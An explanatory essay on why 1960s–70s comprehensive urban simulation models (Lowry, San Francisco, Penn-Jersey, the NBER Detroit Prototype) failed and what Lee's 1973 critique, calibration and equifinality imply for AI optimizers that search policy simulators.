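# Why comprehensive urban simulation models failed, and what that means for AI that optimizes policy

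## What large urban models and AI policy optimizers are

A comprehensive urban model is a computer model that represents a city's land use, housing, jobs, population and often travel together to forecast the effects of policy. Planners in the United States began writing such models around 1960 so they could test a highway, a zoning rule or a renewal scheme before a city committed to it. Agencies later dropped most of these models, and in 1973 the planner Douglass Lee published a "requiem" for them.

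AI researchers have revived this ambition and added policy optimizers, which are algorithms that search for the policy with the highest score in a simulator. A simulator is any model that predicts the outcomes of a proposed policy, whether a person wrote its rules or a machine learned them from data. Researchers have run optimizers inside simulated economies, road networks and populations of language-model agents (programs in which a text-generating AI plays a person). Both the old models and the new systems assume that a change made in the simulator has roughly the consequences it would have outside. An algorithm that tries millions of policies depends on that assumption much more than a planner who tries four.

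### Why the models appeared around 1960

Large urban models grew out of highway planning. Batty (2001) recalls in *Models in planning* that a watchword of planners in the 1950s was that traffic is a function of land use. To forecast traffic in 1980, planners therefore had to forecast where people would live and work that year, district by district. The metropolitan transport studies that came with the federal highway programme needed these forecasts and had the budget to produce them.

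Early on, staff did much of this by judgement. *An Introduction to Urban Development Models and Guidelines for Their Use* (Moore, Ridel and Rodriguez, 1975), a Federal Highway Administration guide, describes Washington's mass transportation study of 1955. Its staff projected population and jobs for each county, then distributed the growth after studying local trends and working with community leaders. The method drew on local knowledge, but nobody could fully document it, and the reasons for a forecast were often lost when a planner left the agency.

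Computers made another method possible. Britton Harris, a planning professor at the University of Pennsylvania, traced its history in the Highway Research Board's *Urban Development Models* (1968), the proceedings of a conference at Dartmouth College. Between 1945 and 1955, transport planners worked out most of their formulas for predicting trips, so these were ready to use when computers arrived. Land-use models developed as an adjunct to that work. They also drew on location theory, the branch of economics about where firms and households settle, and on "social physics", which applied formulas like Newton's law of gravity to the movement of people between places.

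Urban renewal brought money and different questions, about housing and deprivation. Pittsburgh's planning department used a federal grant to set up a Community Renewal Program, whose consultant, CONSAD Research Corp., described its model in *TOMM (Time-Oriented Metropolitan Model)* (1964).

*A Short Course in Model Design* (Lowry, 1970; first published in 1965) attributes the enthusiasm for urban models more to planners' growing awareness that their traditional techniques were inadequate than to any proven merit in the models. It quotes the planner Lowdon Wingo's remark that planners had become prisoners of the discovery that "in the city everything affects everything else." If that is true, separate forecasts for housing and shops will contradict each other, and a single model of everything looks like the remedy.

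Agencies wanted the models to help them choose between policies as well as to forecast. Moore and colleagues cite a survey of 26 major planning agencies, which named analysing policy alternatives as the main purpose of models twice as often as forecasting.

### The Lowry model

Ira Lowry of the RAND Corporation built the model that many later ones copied. He published it in 1964, after working on an economic study of the Pittsburgh region. It is simple enough to work through by hand.

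Lowry divided jobs into basic and service jobs. Basic jobs are at firms, such as steel mills, whose location does not depend on where local people live. Service jobs, which Lowry called "retail", meet residents' needs and include jobs in shops, schools and local government offices. The modeller supplies the location of the basic jobs, the travel times between districts (one-mile squares in Pittsburgh) and the amount of unusable land, and the program then runs a loop.

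1. It works out how many households the existing jobs will support.
2. It gives every district a score for its access to jobs and distributes the households in proportion to the scores. A ceiling on density keeps any one district from overfilling.
3. It works out how many service jobs those households need and places them by access to customers. A district receives either no jobs of a given type or at least a set minimum, since a shopping centre cannot survive on a handful of customers.
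4. The new service workers need homes too, so the program returns to the beginning, and it repeats the loop until the pattern stops changing.

Suppose a town has 1,000 basic jobs, 2 residents for every job, and 0.2 service jobs for every resident. The basic jobs bring 2,000 residents, who need 400 service jobs. Those service jobs bring 800 more residents, who need 160 more service jobs. Each round is 40 per cent as large as the one before, because 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

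| Round | New jobs | New residents | Total jobs | Total residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 800 | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 160 | 320 | 1,560 | 3,120 |
| 4 | 64 | 128 | 1,624 | 3,248 |
| Limit | | | 1,667 | 3,333 |

The textbook chapter *Land-Use and Transportation Modeling II* gives the end point as E = B / (1 − fa), where E is total jobs, B is basic jobs, f is residents per job and a is service jobs per resident. Here E is 1,000 / 0.6, or about 1,667 jobs, and the town has twice as many residents. If f times a reached 1, each round would be at least as large as the last and the town would grow without limit.

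The scores reflect where each suburb is. Suppose all the jobs are in the town centre, with one suburb 10 minutes away and another 20 minutes away, and each suburb's score is 1 divided by its travel time. The near suburb scores 0.1 and the far one 0.05, so two thirds of the residents (2,222) live in the near suburb and 1,111 in the far one. Lowry's own program would also move service jobs towards the households, which would change these numbers, but it would still divide residents according to the scores.

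Lowry reviewed seven urban models, including his own, for the Highway Research Board conference. He acknowledged that his model gives households no characteristic except their number and ignores the buildings already standing in a district. It also has no explicit land prices and no time dimension, so it produces one settled pattern without showing how the city got there. A planner can change a travel time or a density ceiling in such a model and see what happens, but the model has no way to represent a rent subsidy.

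### Calibration, validation and the effect of a policy

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches observed data. In the example town, a planner counts 1,667 jobs, 667 of them in services, and 3,333 residents. Dividing residents by jobs gives 2, and dividing service jobs by residents gives 0.2. These ratios reproduce the town exactly when put back into the formula, because the planner calculated them from the town's own figures. Larger models had many more parameters, which modellers usually fitted with statistical methods such as regression. Moore and colleagues report that where no formula would work, some modellers resorted to "human parameters", meaning that a person of respected judgement altered the output until it looked plausible.

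Validation means testing a model against evidence not used to build or calibrate it. Moore and colleagues recommended starting the model in a past year, having it forecast a later year for which data already existed, and comparing the forecast with the data. Few agencies did this with the models they had been using. Some lacked the data and some had more urgent work. Moore and colleagues add that few advocates of modelling wanted to dwell on its past deficiencies.

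The intervention effect is the change in an outcome that a policy causes, as distinct from the level of the outcome. Suppose the example town attracts a plant with 100 basic jobs. The formula now gives 1,833 jobs and 3,667 residents, so the predicted effect of the plant is 167 jobs and 333 residents. But if the plant hires unemployed residents of the town, no families arrive and the population stays at 3,333. The population forecast is then only 10 per cent too high, an error many planners would have accepted, but the predicted effect on population is entirely wrong because the plant added no residents.

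Matching today's city is therefore a weak test of a model meant for choosing policies. In the two-suburb example, if a new road cuts the far suburb's trip from 20 minutes to 15, that suburb's score rises from 0.05 to 0.067, its share of residents rises from a third to two fifths, and the model predicts 222 more people there. A rival model might ignore travel time and assume that people settle in proportion to the land zoned for housing. If the near suburb has twice as much of that land as the far one, the rival also puts 2,222 people in the near suburb and 1,111 in the far one. It fits the present town perfectly, and it predicts that the road will move nobody. Calibration to the present town cannot distinguish the two models, but evidence from a road that opened in the past could, particularly if a similar suburb without a new road were available for comparison.

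Forecasting a past decade is a weaker test of a model than one might hope. Most of the houses standing in 1975 already stood in 1965, so a model can score well largely by predicting little change. Policies may also change behaviour that the model treats as fixed. Harris observed that every urban model of the period relied on some constancy in how people behave, and that Lowry's relied on constant travel behaviour. Tolls and new railways are meant to change travel behaviour.

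Planners nonetheless used the models mainly to compare plans. Moore and colleagues advised readers that relative results often mattered more than absolute ones. For example, if one plan yields 1,000 dwellings in a district and another yields 600, the useful finding is the 40 per cent drop. This advice is reasonable if a model's errors are the same under both plans and so cancel, but calibration doesn't ensure that they are the same.

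### How a policy optimizer works

A policy optimizer repeatedly proposes a policy, simulates it, scores the outcome, and uses the score to revise the policy.

Suppose the council of the example town wants its far suburb to grow and scores each policy by the number of people living there. The optimizer proposes a road that cuts the trip to 15 minutes, which scores 1,333. A 10-minute trip scores 1,667, and a 5-minute trip scores 2,222. At one minute, the formula puts 3,030 of the town's 3,333 residents in the far suburb. The score omits the cost of the road, and the 5-minute and one-minute results are extrapolations, because nobody has observed a trip to either suburb shorter than 10 minutes. Lowry's density ceiling would block some of this if it were set correctly. Searches tend to reach solutions like this for mathematical reasons, which a more elaborate simulator does not by itself remove.

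Many AI systems do the search by reinforcement learning, which trains a decision rule by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) applied it to income tax. Its simulated economy has four or ten workers who gather materials, trade and build houses. A neural network controls each worker, whose reward rises with after-tax income and falls with effort. Another network, the planner, sets tax rates at the start of each simulated year and is rewarded for improving a measure of social welfare. The workers and the planner adjust to each other during training.

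The word "policy" has two meanings in this work. In government, a policy is a measure such as a tax schedule or a zoning rule. In reinforcement learning, it is the trained function that determines what an actor does based on what it observes. Zheng and colleagues' planner has a policy in the technical sense, a neural network, which outputs policies in the ordinary sense, tax rates. Each simulated worker also has a policy, but only in the technical sense.

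Planners using the older models did far less searching. Moore and colleagues told agencies to bundle their proposed changes into a few distinct packages, partly to save computer runs. People devised these packages, such as a medium-density corridor plan or a different order for building the roads. Installing, calibrating and applying a model took at least nine months with the data in good order, and almost two years otherwise. Some modellers did use optimization. Batty mentions attempts to optimize a city against planning goals, and the Penn Jersey model for the Philadelphia region contained a routine that maximized the total rent households could pay. But that routine was meant to imitate a competitive land market, and Lowry complained that readers kept mistaking it for a search for the best city.

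Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, describe their method as comparing billions of economic designs. They chose simulation because governments have few chances to experiment with real taxes, and because historical data do not show how people will respond to a policy they have never faced, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. Their simulated workers adapt to each new tax, but this only partly solves the problem because the researchers chose the workers' goals and abilities. They also warn against applying their conclusions to any real economy. No person can review billions of designs before the simulator scores them. Planners who compared four packages could have missed a better one, but they had at least rejected the one-minute road before anyone ran the model.

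## The renewal models of San Francisco and Pittsburgh, and Lee's 1973 critique

In 1959 Congress began paying American cities to plan urban renewal across their whole territory instead of one clearance site at a time. The scheme, the Community Renewal Program, financed two of the best-known urban simulations of the 1960s, in San Francisco and Pittsburgh. In an early report, *The Community Renewal Program*, the American Society of Planning Officials saw "exciting possibilities" in the scheme but thought that most cities had not got far enough for anyone to judge it. The society also warned that whether families displaced by clearance could find new homes might depend on how far the city's housing market opened to minority families.

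San Francisco's City Planning Commission hired Arthur D. Little, a Massachusetts consulting firm, which had produced the 393-page *Data abstracts, San Francisco community renewal program* by December 1963. Pittsburgh's planners turned to the University of Pittsburgh and to CONSAD, whose Time-Oriented Metropolitan Model extended Lowry's model to forecast the city period by period. San Francisco's consultants instead left out travel, perhaps because the city is so compact, and put all their detail into the housing market.

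### Inside the San Francisco model

*A Simulation Model for Renewal Programming* (Robinson, Wolfe and Barringer, 1965) described a model that simulates the separate private decisions that change a city's housing and shows how public programmes affect them. Officials could enter a dated list of zoning changes, public housing, rent subsidies or mortgage guarantees, and the model would advance in two-year steps.

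Lowry analyzed how the model worked for the Highway Research Board conference. The model sorted households into 114 types by size, stage of family life, race and income. It sorted dwellings by structure, tenure, number of rooms, condition and kind of neighbourhood, which gave more than 1,100 possible classes. Each household type had a ranked list of 50 housing classes and a range of rents it would pay. The richest households chose first. Each took the dwelling it most preferred among those it could afford, and the next household chose from what remained.

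Suppose three flats rent for $180, $100 and $80 a month, and three families can pay up to $200, $140 and $60. All three prefer the $100 flat, and the first family takes it. The second cannot afford $180, so it takes the $80 flat. The third finds nothing, and the $180 flat stands empty. In the model, such mismatches were market signals. Rules written by the consultants determined when it would be profitable for landlords to cut the rent, repair or neglect the building, demolish it or build a new one. The resulting housing stock became the starting point for the next two years.

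Suppose the city gives the poorest family a $20 subsidy, so that it can pay $80. The second family has already taken the $80 flat, so the subsidy houses nobody in that round. It can help only later, if a landlord notices that a tenant can pay $80 and provides housing at that price. The forecast effect of the subsidy therefore depends almost entirely on the model's rules for how landlords behave.

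The preference lists had a subtler problem. The consultants derived them, by a complicated method, from how often each type of household occupied each class of housing in 1960. Lowry objected that the model treated the lists as pure preferences when budgets and prices had already shaped them. A poor family's list would tend to rank cheap flats highly because poor families lived in what they could afford, and the model then applied the family's budget as a further limit. If a subsidy raised that budget, the list could keep the family in the same kind of flat, and the model would predict that subsidies do little to move people.

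The lists for black households were distorted in the same way, but more severely. Discrimination limited where black families could live in 1960, and a list built from their addresses treats that restriction as a preference. The Society of Planning Officials had said that opening the housing market might be key to relocation, and this model would have been poorly suited to studying that. Both flaws distort the estimated effect of an intervention, which was what the city wanted to know, though neither would do much damage to a description of San Francisco in 1960.

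Each run forecast construction, demolition, the condition of the housing stock, rents and occupancy at two-year intervals. The builders admitted that nobody could determine the accuracy of these forecasts with the data then available, and Lowry thought the same was true, with little qualification, of the other six models in his review. He doubted the San Francisco model's value as a literal forecaster but considered it highly educational, because someone who ran it repeatedly under slightly different assumptions would learn about consequences that are hard to imagine unaided.

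Douglass Lee reported in 1973 that San Francisco had invested $500,000 (around $5 million today) in its model and had in effect abandoned it because it was too expensive to use. Cost probably wasn't the only reason. Agencies do pay high running costs for tools they rely on, and it is hard to rely on forecasts whose makers cannot say how accurate they are.

### Brewer's appraisal of the two projects

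Garry Brewer, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, studied both projects and interviewed the people involved. In *Evaluation and Innovation in Urban Research*, Brewer (1970) complained that advocates defended simulation by its potential and seldom by its results. He thought that if this continued, it would harm both the method and the attempt to solve social problems with it. He proposed judging simulations by a fixed set of questions, which he called an appraisal function, and expanded the work into a book, *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and the Consultant*. *Problems in Urban Modeling* (DeLeon, 1973), an approving review by a RAND colleague, listed the book's four standards of appraisal as pragmatic, technical, theoretical and ethical.

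The pragmatic standard is whether the model works for the people who commissioned it. San Francisco's did not, since the city stopped using it. The technical standard covers data, calibration and programming, and the theoretical standard covers whether the relationships inside the model describe a city sensibly. Arthur D. Little could have counted every dwelling correctly and still failed the theoretical standard by confusing the homes people occupied with the homes they wanted. The ethical standard covers who gains and loses when officials act on the output, and how honestly the builders describe the model's limits. By that standard, the lists for black households matter a good deal, even if their effect on the total error was small.

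Brewer listed salesmanship and "vastly different orientations" among the participants as deficiencies. Similar differences were evident at the 1967 conference, where some attendees argued that elected officials cared mainly about narrow, short-run issues, while the models addressed broad, long-run change. Brian Barber, of Boston's metropolitan planning agency, explained that public agencies worked to deadlines and wanted a model that could do many jobs, even if its reliability was low. University researchers cared more about theory. Barber counted "propaganda value" among the benefits of a model, because one agreed set of forecasts could unify a staff. He also thought the decision-makers had more confidence in the results than his staff did.

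That last remark suggests how an unreliable model could survive for a while without anyone acting in bad faith. The consultant wanted the contract and the chance to do research, the official wanted a common set of numbers, and the politician wanted an answer. Only the staff who ran the program were well placed to see how weak the numbers were, and they had their own reasons to keep the project going.

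### The faults that computers and data could reduce

Lee, who taught planning at Berkeley, published "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" in May 1973. He concluded that the models had achieved essentially none of the goals set for them, and argued that for each goal planners had either a cheaper way to reach it or a more useful question to ask. He blamed seven faults. *City and Regional Planning Software in Context* (Phelan 2009), a University of Texas thesis, turned them into a scheme for rating modern planning software, which is some evidence that the faults were not limited to the computers of Lee's time. Some of the seven, however, were largely due to the equipment.

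The clearest case is mechanicalness, Lee's term for the way a computer's method of solving a model affects the answer. Computers round numbers, and they often solve models by repeated approximation, which may stop before the answer has settled. The Penn-Jersey model, begun around 1960 for the Philadelphia region's transport study, had a related problem. It matched groups of households with groups of dwellings using linear programming, a method for finding the best combination of quantities that can vary smoothly. Linear programming handled these groups badly, which threatened the solution.

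In the original version, households could pay to remodel or replace a building. Partly because the mathematics handled whole units poorly, the modellers removed that option and held the stock of dwellings fixed, which changed what the model assumed about the city. Modern solvers handle whole units far better, so a modeller today would face less pressure to make that change.

Expensiveness also came partly from the equipment. Computer time was expensive in the 1960s and is cheap now, so a city today could run a model the size of San Francisco's thousands of times. But computers were only part of the expense. Britton Harris told the 1967 conference about a model that took three days to conceive and two years to implement. Programming typically took more than a year, and Harris thought difficult calibration was probably the main reason it took so long. Cheaper computing does not remove that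 work, because someone still has to decide what a poor fit means and what to change.

Lee used "hungriness" to mean the models' need for data. Harris, who was much friendlier to models, called the delay and frustration of assembling data "by far the most substantial obstacle" to making them work. Penn-Jersey was the extreme case in Lowry's review. It needed every household in the region classified by income, consumption tastes and daily travel. It also needed all residential sites grouped into districts uniform in lot size, building type and amenities, and the access from each district to each set of destinations. The transport study eventually abandoned the model for other approaches, but Harris's group at the University of Pennsylvania kept developing it. Seven years after the start, Lowry observed, it was "still not married to data."

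Crecine, who had written the Pittsburgh model, also acknowledged in *Computer Simulation in Urban Research* (1967) that lack of data was the limit on models of urban growth.

Property records and satellite images have since met much of these models' need for data. But the San Francisco model also needed a forecast of the number of households in each of 114 types for every two-year step of an 18-year run, a total of 1,026 numbers that had to come from outside the model. Even a better census could not have supplied these numbers, and any errors in them would have passed directly into the model's forecasts of rents and construction.

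Lee called the models gross because, despite their ambition and the list of 1,100 kinds of dwelling, they worked at too coarse a level to help most policymakers. In the San Francisco model, a household chose a class of housing, and chance decided which two-acre parcel of that class it went to. The parcel had no exact position within its district, which was about the size of a census tract, and its dwellings did not need to be next to one another. An official could not use the model to find out how clearing one block would affect the streets around it. Pittsburgh's one-mile squares were coarser still, since a 30-acre clearance site would cover less than a twentieth of one.

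With more memory and finer maps, a modeller can use smaller squares, but the predictions may not become more accurate. The modeller must then explain why a family chose one street over the next, and local chance events matter more at that scale.

### The faults that they could not reach

Lee's complaint of complicatedness was about interactions between variables. In a model with 20 variables, where any variable might affect any other, there are 380 possible links, too many to keep in mind when interpreting a result. Errors also compound across the links. If a forecast passes through five stages that multiply together, and each stage is 10 per cent too high, the result is 61 per cent too high. If the errors are random and independent, some cancel, and the typical error is nearer 22 per cent, still more than twice the error at any one stage.

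The economist William Alonso made a similar argument at the 1967 conference. He recommended simple models for practical planning and thought that complex ones belonged in universities. Faster computers don't reduce this problem and may make it worse, because they make it easier to add variables.

Hypercomprehensiveness, in Phelan's quotation from Lee, means that builders tried to copy too complex a system at once and expected the result to serve too many purposes. San Francisco wanted one program to judge zoning, public housing, subsidies and mortgage guarantees. Penn-Jersey's designers originally planned to link it with other models to forecast the location of everything in the region. Lee rejected the builders' usual assumption that leaving out a component causes error and that adding it will therefore improve the model, arguing that "every additional component introduces less that is known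 than is not known."

Lee's claim that each component added to a model brings in more that is unknown than known is too strong as a general law. A model of where commuters live can include travel time, for example, which planners in 1960 understood rather well. But the claim is fair for the landlord rules in the San Francisco model, since no one had good evidence on how owners decide whether to repair or demolish. The model still needed some such rules once the city wanted to know about rent subsidies, so the trouble lay in the question as much as in the program.

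The remaining fault, which Lee called wrongheadedness, is the most serious of the seven for anyone who wants to act on a model's results. He meant a gap, usually unnoticed, between what people think a model does and what its equations do. San Francisco's "preferences" are one example. Another comes from EMPIRIC, which the Traffic Research Corporation built for Boston. Its equations linked changes in a district's share of one regional total, such as residents, to changes in its shares of others, such as shop jobs. Lowry found this puzzling because the fitted links were the same whether the region as a whole was growing or shrinking.

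Here is a simplified version with invented figures. A district has 10,000 of a region's 100,000 residents and 2,000 of its 20,000 shop jobs, or 10 per cent of each. The equation adds half a percentage point to the district's share of shop jobs for every point it gains in its share of residents. If 3,500 people move to the district from elsewhere in the region, its share of residents rises to 13.5 per cent and its share of shop jobs to 11.75 per cent, so it gains 350 jobs. If the same number arrive while the region grows to 150,000 residents and its shop jobs stay at 20,000, the district's share of residents falls to 9 per cent and its share of shop jobs to 9.5 per cent, so it loses 100 jobs.

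A planner who had heard that the model makes shops follow residents would expect a gain in both cases. The result is plausible because other districts have grown faster, and the equation describes how districts compete for shares. But the planner thinks it describes what 3,500 new customers will do for local shops. More data would make the estimate of the half-point more precise but would not correct this misunderstanding. Someone has to read the equation and compare it with the claim. Lee recommended starting from a particular policy problem and keeping the model simple enough for its users to follow.

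### Harris's reply, and Lee's second look

In 1994 the planners' journal reopened the argument to mark two decades since Lee's article. Harris thought Lee had been shortsighted about models. He wrote that the article had "extensive adverse effects, partly on modeling but largely on planning," and that planners had harmed themselves by following Lee's advice. He feared that the profession had given up a way of working out consequences and put nothing comparable in its place.

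Harris had a stake in this, having guided Penn-Jersey both at the transport study and at the university, but he did not believe the record was good. In his 1968 summary he had already conceded that data were the main obstacle and that calibration took a lot of time. He and Lee agreed on many of the facts but drew different conclusions. Harris thought the technique was young and would improve with patience, while Lee saw little reason to expect another decade of the same work to go differently.

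In a 1994 retrospective, Lee apologized for the tone of his 1973 article, which he called "argumentative, confrontational, and flamboyant." According to Phelan, he explained that he had written it partly to give his Berkeley students something to cite if they rejected the fashionable approach, since little in the academic journals strongly condemned the models. Lee had also written in 1973 that he did not wish to discourage people from applying quantitative methods to cities, but many planners evidently missed that passage or found it convenient to ignore.

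Computers had been getting faster for twenty years by 1994, so that year is a fair point at which to check which faults faster computers could fix. Phelan quotes the German modeller Michael Wegener's judgement from that year that large urban models had nowhere become a routine part of metropolitan planning. Batty (1994), in *A Chronicle of Scientific Planning*, saw an urgent need for new urban theories. These complaints suggest that hardware was not the main constraint. Later modellers, including UrbanSim's builders, answered some of Lee's points by changing the design of their models as well as the scale.

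### How much the models were to blame

Public faith in expert planning was collapsing at about the same time, so Lee may have been attacking something already in decline. Phelan says two events shook the profession. In 1971 opponents defeated the expressway that Robert Moses, New York's dominant builder of public works, had wanted to build across lower Manhattan. In 1972 the authorities in St Louis began demolishing Pruitt-Igoe, a huge public housing project. Phelan also quotes the historian Peter Hall, who described the typical new planner as analysing computer output on traffic in 1965 and talking late into the night with community groups in 1975. Even an accurate land-use model would have been little help in that later work. Phelan therefore thinks Harris overstated Lee's influence.

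The dates nonetheless count against the models. Penn-Jersey's own sponsors had abandoned it by 1967, and Boston had replaced another model, POLIMETRIC, with EMPIRIC. No protest movement forced these decisions. The disappointment also extended beyond urban models. In *On Complaints About Applying Models Effectively*, a paper from an international research institute in Austria, Orchard-Hays noted that it had recently been expressed at least six times within two or three months. United States government surveys had found that agencies could not properly use the large models they had bought from contractors. In April 1977 the National Bureau of Standards held a workshop on the problem. The papers, published in *Utility and Use of Large-Scale Mathematical Models* (1979), covered military as well as civilian models. Defence analysts did not face neighbourhood opposition, so the revolt against urban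 renewal cannot explain their difficulties.

Brewer (1972) qualifies both explanations in *A Book Review of New Tools for Urban Management*. He considered projects that included choosing sites for firehouses in East Lansing and planning the new city of Columbia, Maryland, and concluded that the main obstacles were political, economic and administrative. Better technique alone would not have overcome these, and a planning department without authority over housing could not have carried out even an excellent plan.

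The models' own faults seem sufficient to explain why agencies gave up the first generation. The political turn better explains why so few of them paid for a second. Both causes applied in San Francisco. The Who Rules America website's timeline of the city's neighbourhood politics records that a Latino neighbourhood stopped a renewal plan in 1968. That same year, a black neighbourhood group won a court order withholding federal money from another project until the housing department followed its own rules. In 1970 a court halted a renewal project after questioning the substance of its plan for where displaced families would live.

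A simulation of the city's housing market might have been useful evidence on that point. Arthur D. Little's model could identify families that found no housing within their budgets. It then treated them as a signal to landlords, and Lowry noticed that it was vague about what happened to them afterwards.

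## The Detroit housing model that could not be calibrated

A year before Lee's article, economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research institute in the United States, tried to give urban models a better theory. In 1972 they published a book about the first version of their model, the Detroit Prototype. In its opening chapter, *The NBER Urban Simulation Model*, Ingram, Kain and Ginn (1972) complained that earlier models used elaborate statistics but little theory to describe where households lived, and rarely included supply, demand or prices. In their own model, households would weigh prices when choosing a home, and owners would build or repair when it was profitable. The economists hoped to use it on questions such as whether a housing allowance would get poor families better homes or merely raise prices and enrich landlords.

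The model's builders wrote that misleading models could do more harm to public policy than no models at all. They said their own was not yet suitable for analysing policy, and much of their book explains why.

### How the model worked

The modelled region had 44 residential zones and 19 workplaces. The program sorted households into 72 classes by income, education, age and family size, and homes into 27 types by structure, size, lot and condition. It then simulated changes in the region one period at a time, normally a year.

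In *Modeling Demographic Behavior*, Ingram, Kain and Ginn (1972) explain that the model started with the change in jobs at each workplace, which the user had to supply because research on where industry settles had not yet produced rules that could be programmed. The program used a table of worker characteristics to convert the jobs into workers with a given income and education. It then estimated how many households at each workplace would look for a home that year by applying a moving rate to each class and adjusting the result where employers were hiring or laying off. The Detroit survey had no detailed information on moving, so the modellers took the rates for moves within the region from a sample of 3,000 households in San Francisco.

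The model next assigned movers to types of housing, using the gross price, which is the price of a home plus the cost of travelling from it to work. In *Modeling the Housing Market*, Ingram, Kain and Ginn (1972) valued an hour of travel at four tenths of the hourly wage and a mile of driving at 4 cents, and assumed a speed of 24 miles an hour. At 42 trips a month, living half an hour further from work cost someone who earned $3.75 an hour about $52 more a month, and someone who earned $6.75 about $77 more. The same house therefore had different gross prices for different workers. A set of demand equations used the gross prices and the household's class to calculate the percentage of movers who would choose each of the 27 housing types.

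Owners and builders responded to prices too. If the difference in value between a sound house and a deteriorating one covered the cost of repairs, some owners in that zone repaired. If not, some let their buildings decline. The program then listed the profitable ways to build on vacant land or convert one type of building into another, and ranked them by rate of profit. It worked down the list, limiting each option to what the available sites, zoning rules and demand allowed.

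Finally, the program placed the movers in zones. For each type of housing, it used linear programming, as Penn-Jersey had, to assign households to available homes at the lowest total cost of travel to work. This calculation also yields a "shadow price" for each zone, the amount total travel cost would fall if the zone had one more home. In a three-zone example from Ingram and colleagues, one more home would save 50 in zone A, 30 in zone B and nothing in zone C, which has vacancies. If it costs 200 to provide a home in zone C, the prices are 250, 230 and 200. Since house prices change slowly, the program blended these with the prices people had expected and used the result to start the next period.

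An error in the demand equations would therefore spread. If too many movers chose one type of home, its price would rise, builders would supply more of it, and the next year's households would choose based on the wrong prices.

### Two prices for 27 types of home

To start, the model needed a price for each type of home in each zone, or 1,188 prices. A zone typically contained many census tracts, and the census published only two prices for each tract, the median rent of rented homes and the median value of owner-occupied detached houses. Nobody could work out from these medians what a dilapidated five-room house cost in a tract where most houses were large and sound. Ingram, Kain and Ginn (1972) also note in *Status of the Modeling Effort* that the prices dated from 1960, while the housing choices they were meant to explain dated from 1961 to 1965, and that relative prices had undoubtedly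 changed in between.

The data on housing choices came from a 1965 transport survey, which recorded each household's building type but not the home's rent, value, number of rooms, lot size or condition. The modellers filled in the rest from tract figures. They estimated the demand equations only from white, single-worker households that had moved in the previous four years. In *Detroit and the Modeled City*, Ingram, Kain and Ginn (1972) caution readers against taking the model to represent Detroit "in any strict sense."

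Lee would soon call this need for data "hungriness," but a larger survey of the same kind would not have met it. The modellers could have used correct demand equations to get a consistent set of prices by running the program over several periods. They believed they could also have used correct prices to find the demand equations, eventually, by trial and error. They had neither, and concluded that a satisfactory calibration for Detroit "appeared nearly impossible."

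### Parameters that fit equally well

Equifinality means that different parameter values or model structures fit the same data equally well. In the two-suburb example, two different structures, one based on travel time and the other on zoned land, reproduced the same town. Equifinality can also occur within a single model.

Suppose households choose between two zones, and the first zone's share of them is e^U/(1 + e^U), where e is about 2.718 and U measures how much more attractive the first zone is than the second. When U is 0, the share is 50 per cent. Let U = a × (rent advantage) + b × (travel advantage), where a and b are the weights households give to cheap rent and short journeys. If a planner measures both advantages as 1 and observes a share of 88 per cent, U must be about 2, so every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits the data equally well.

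Now the city plans a road that makes the rival zone just as quick to reach, which cuts the travel advantage to 0. U then equals a, and the forecast depends on a number the data did not determine.

| Weight on rent (a) | Weight on travel (b) | Share today | Forecast share after the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | −1 | 88% | 95% |

The intervention effect could be nothing, a loss of 38 points or even a gain. Interviewing a million more households in the same zone would only confirm that the weights add up to 2. The planner needs data from a zone where the two advantages differ by a good deal. Suppose a second zone has a rent advantage of 1 and a travel advantage of 0.9, and that both true weights are 1. Its true share is 87 per cent. If the survey finds 88 per cent, the best-fitting weights become 2 for rent and 0 for travel,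 and this one-point error moves the forecast after the road from 73 to 88 per cent.

Detroit's data had this weakness because the relative prices of different kinds of housing tended to move together from one workplace to another, so the modellers had trouble separating their effects. Ingram, Kain and Ginn (1972), in *Gross Price Effects and Estimation of Submarket Demand Parameters*, fitted eight prices at a time to data from about 40 workplaces. By their theory, when one type of housing becomes dearer, more households should choose each of the other types. For higher-income households, 27 of the 64 estimates of this effect had the wrong sign, like the −1 in the table, and for lower-income households 30 of 64 did. Only four in each group were significantly wrong by the usual statistical test, so the data left the estimates uncertain more than they refuted the theory. The modellers' equations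 that used travel time alone, without house prices, did at least as well, which suggests that the price data added little except noise.

Race raised the same problem. Ingram and colleagues wanted a later version to include discrimination, and considered either estimating separate demand equations for black and white households or barring black households from certain zones. Because segregation was so intense, they expected the two approaches to give virtually identical results. But a fair-housing law would have very different effects in them. It would let black households move into the barred zones, while demand equations estimated under segregation would tend to keep them where they were, as San Francisco's preference lists did. The modellers hoped to choose the approach that better reproduced American cities, but this test could not distinguish approaches that gave the same results.

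### More detail and more adjustment by hand

The Detroit Prototype had so many parameters relative to its data that the modellers could not estimate most of them. Overfitting usually means a less extreme problem, in which a model has enough parameters to match chance patterns in its data and then predicts badly elsewhere.

The model would have needed 52,488 price coefficients for each of its 72 household classes to respond to prices differently. The modellers assumed that only income affected the response, which reduced the number to 2,916, plus 1,944 constants for the other differences between households. From the Detroit data they could estimate price effects for only nine broad housing types and two income groups, or 144 coefficients. They extended these to 27 types and four income groups, guided by general patterns in several cities, and called the result a "somewhat artful translation."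 The model therefore had about 20 price coefficients for every one they had estimated. They judged the resulting demand equations unsatisfactory and blamed them for several peculiarities in the model's behaviour.

The number of price coefficients grows with the square of the number of housing types, because the demand for each type depends on the price of every type. Doubling the types quadruples the coefficients, so a survey would need four times as many households to keep the same number per coefficient. A modeller who adds detail to make a model more realistic can therefore end up with less reliable estimates for each part of the city.

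The team next moved to Pittsburgh, where a 1968 survey had recorded the rent or value of each home and described the home much more fully. The new version, Pittsburgh I, had 40 housing types and 96 household classes. By the counting rule used for Detroit, it needed 6,400 price coefficients and 3,840 constants, about twice the earlier total. Some of the extra detail was justified, such as the distinction between good and poor neighbourhoods, but it meant that more parameters had to be estimated from the better data. Ingram and colleagues reported substantial progress on calibration, but they were still far from satisfied with the price coefficients and considered neither version good enough for serious policy work. They also worried that Pittsburgh's steep terrain, steel industry and slow growth made it a poor guide to other cities.

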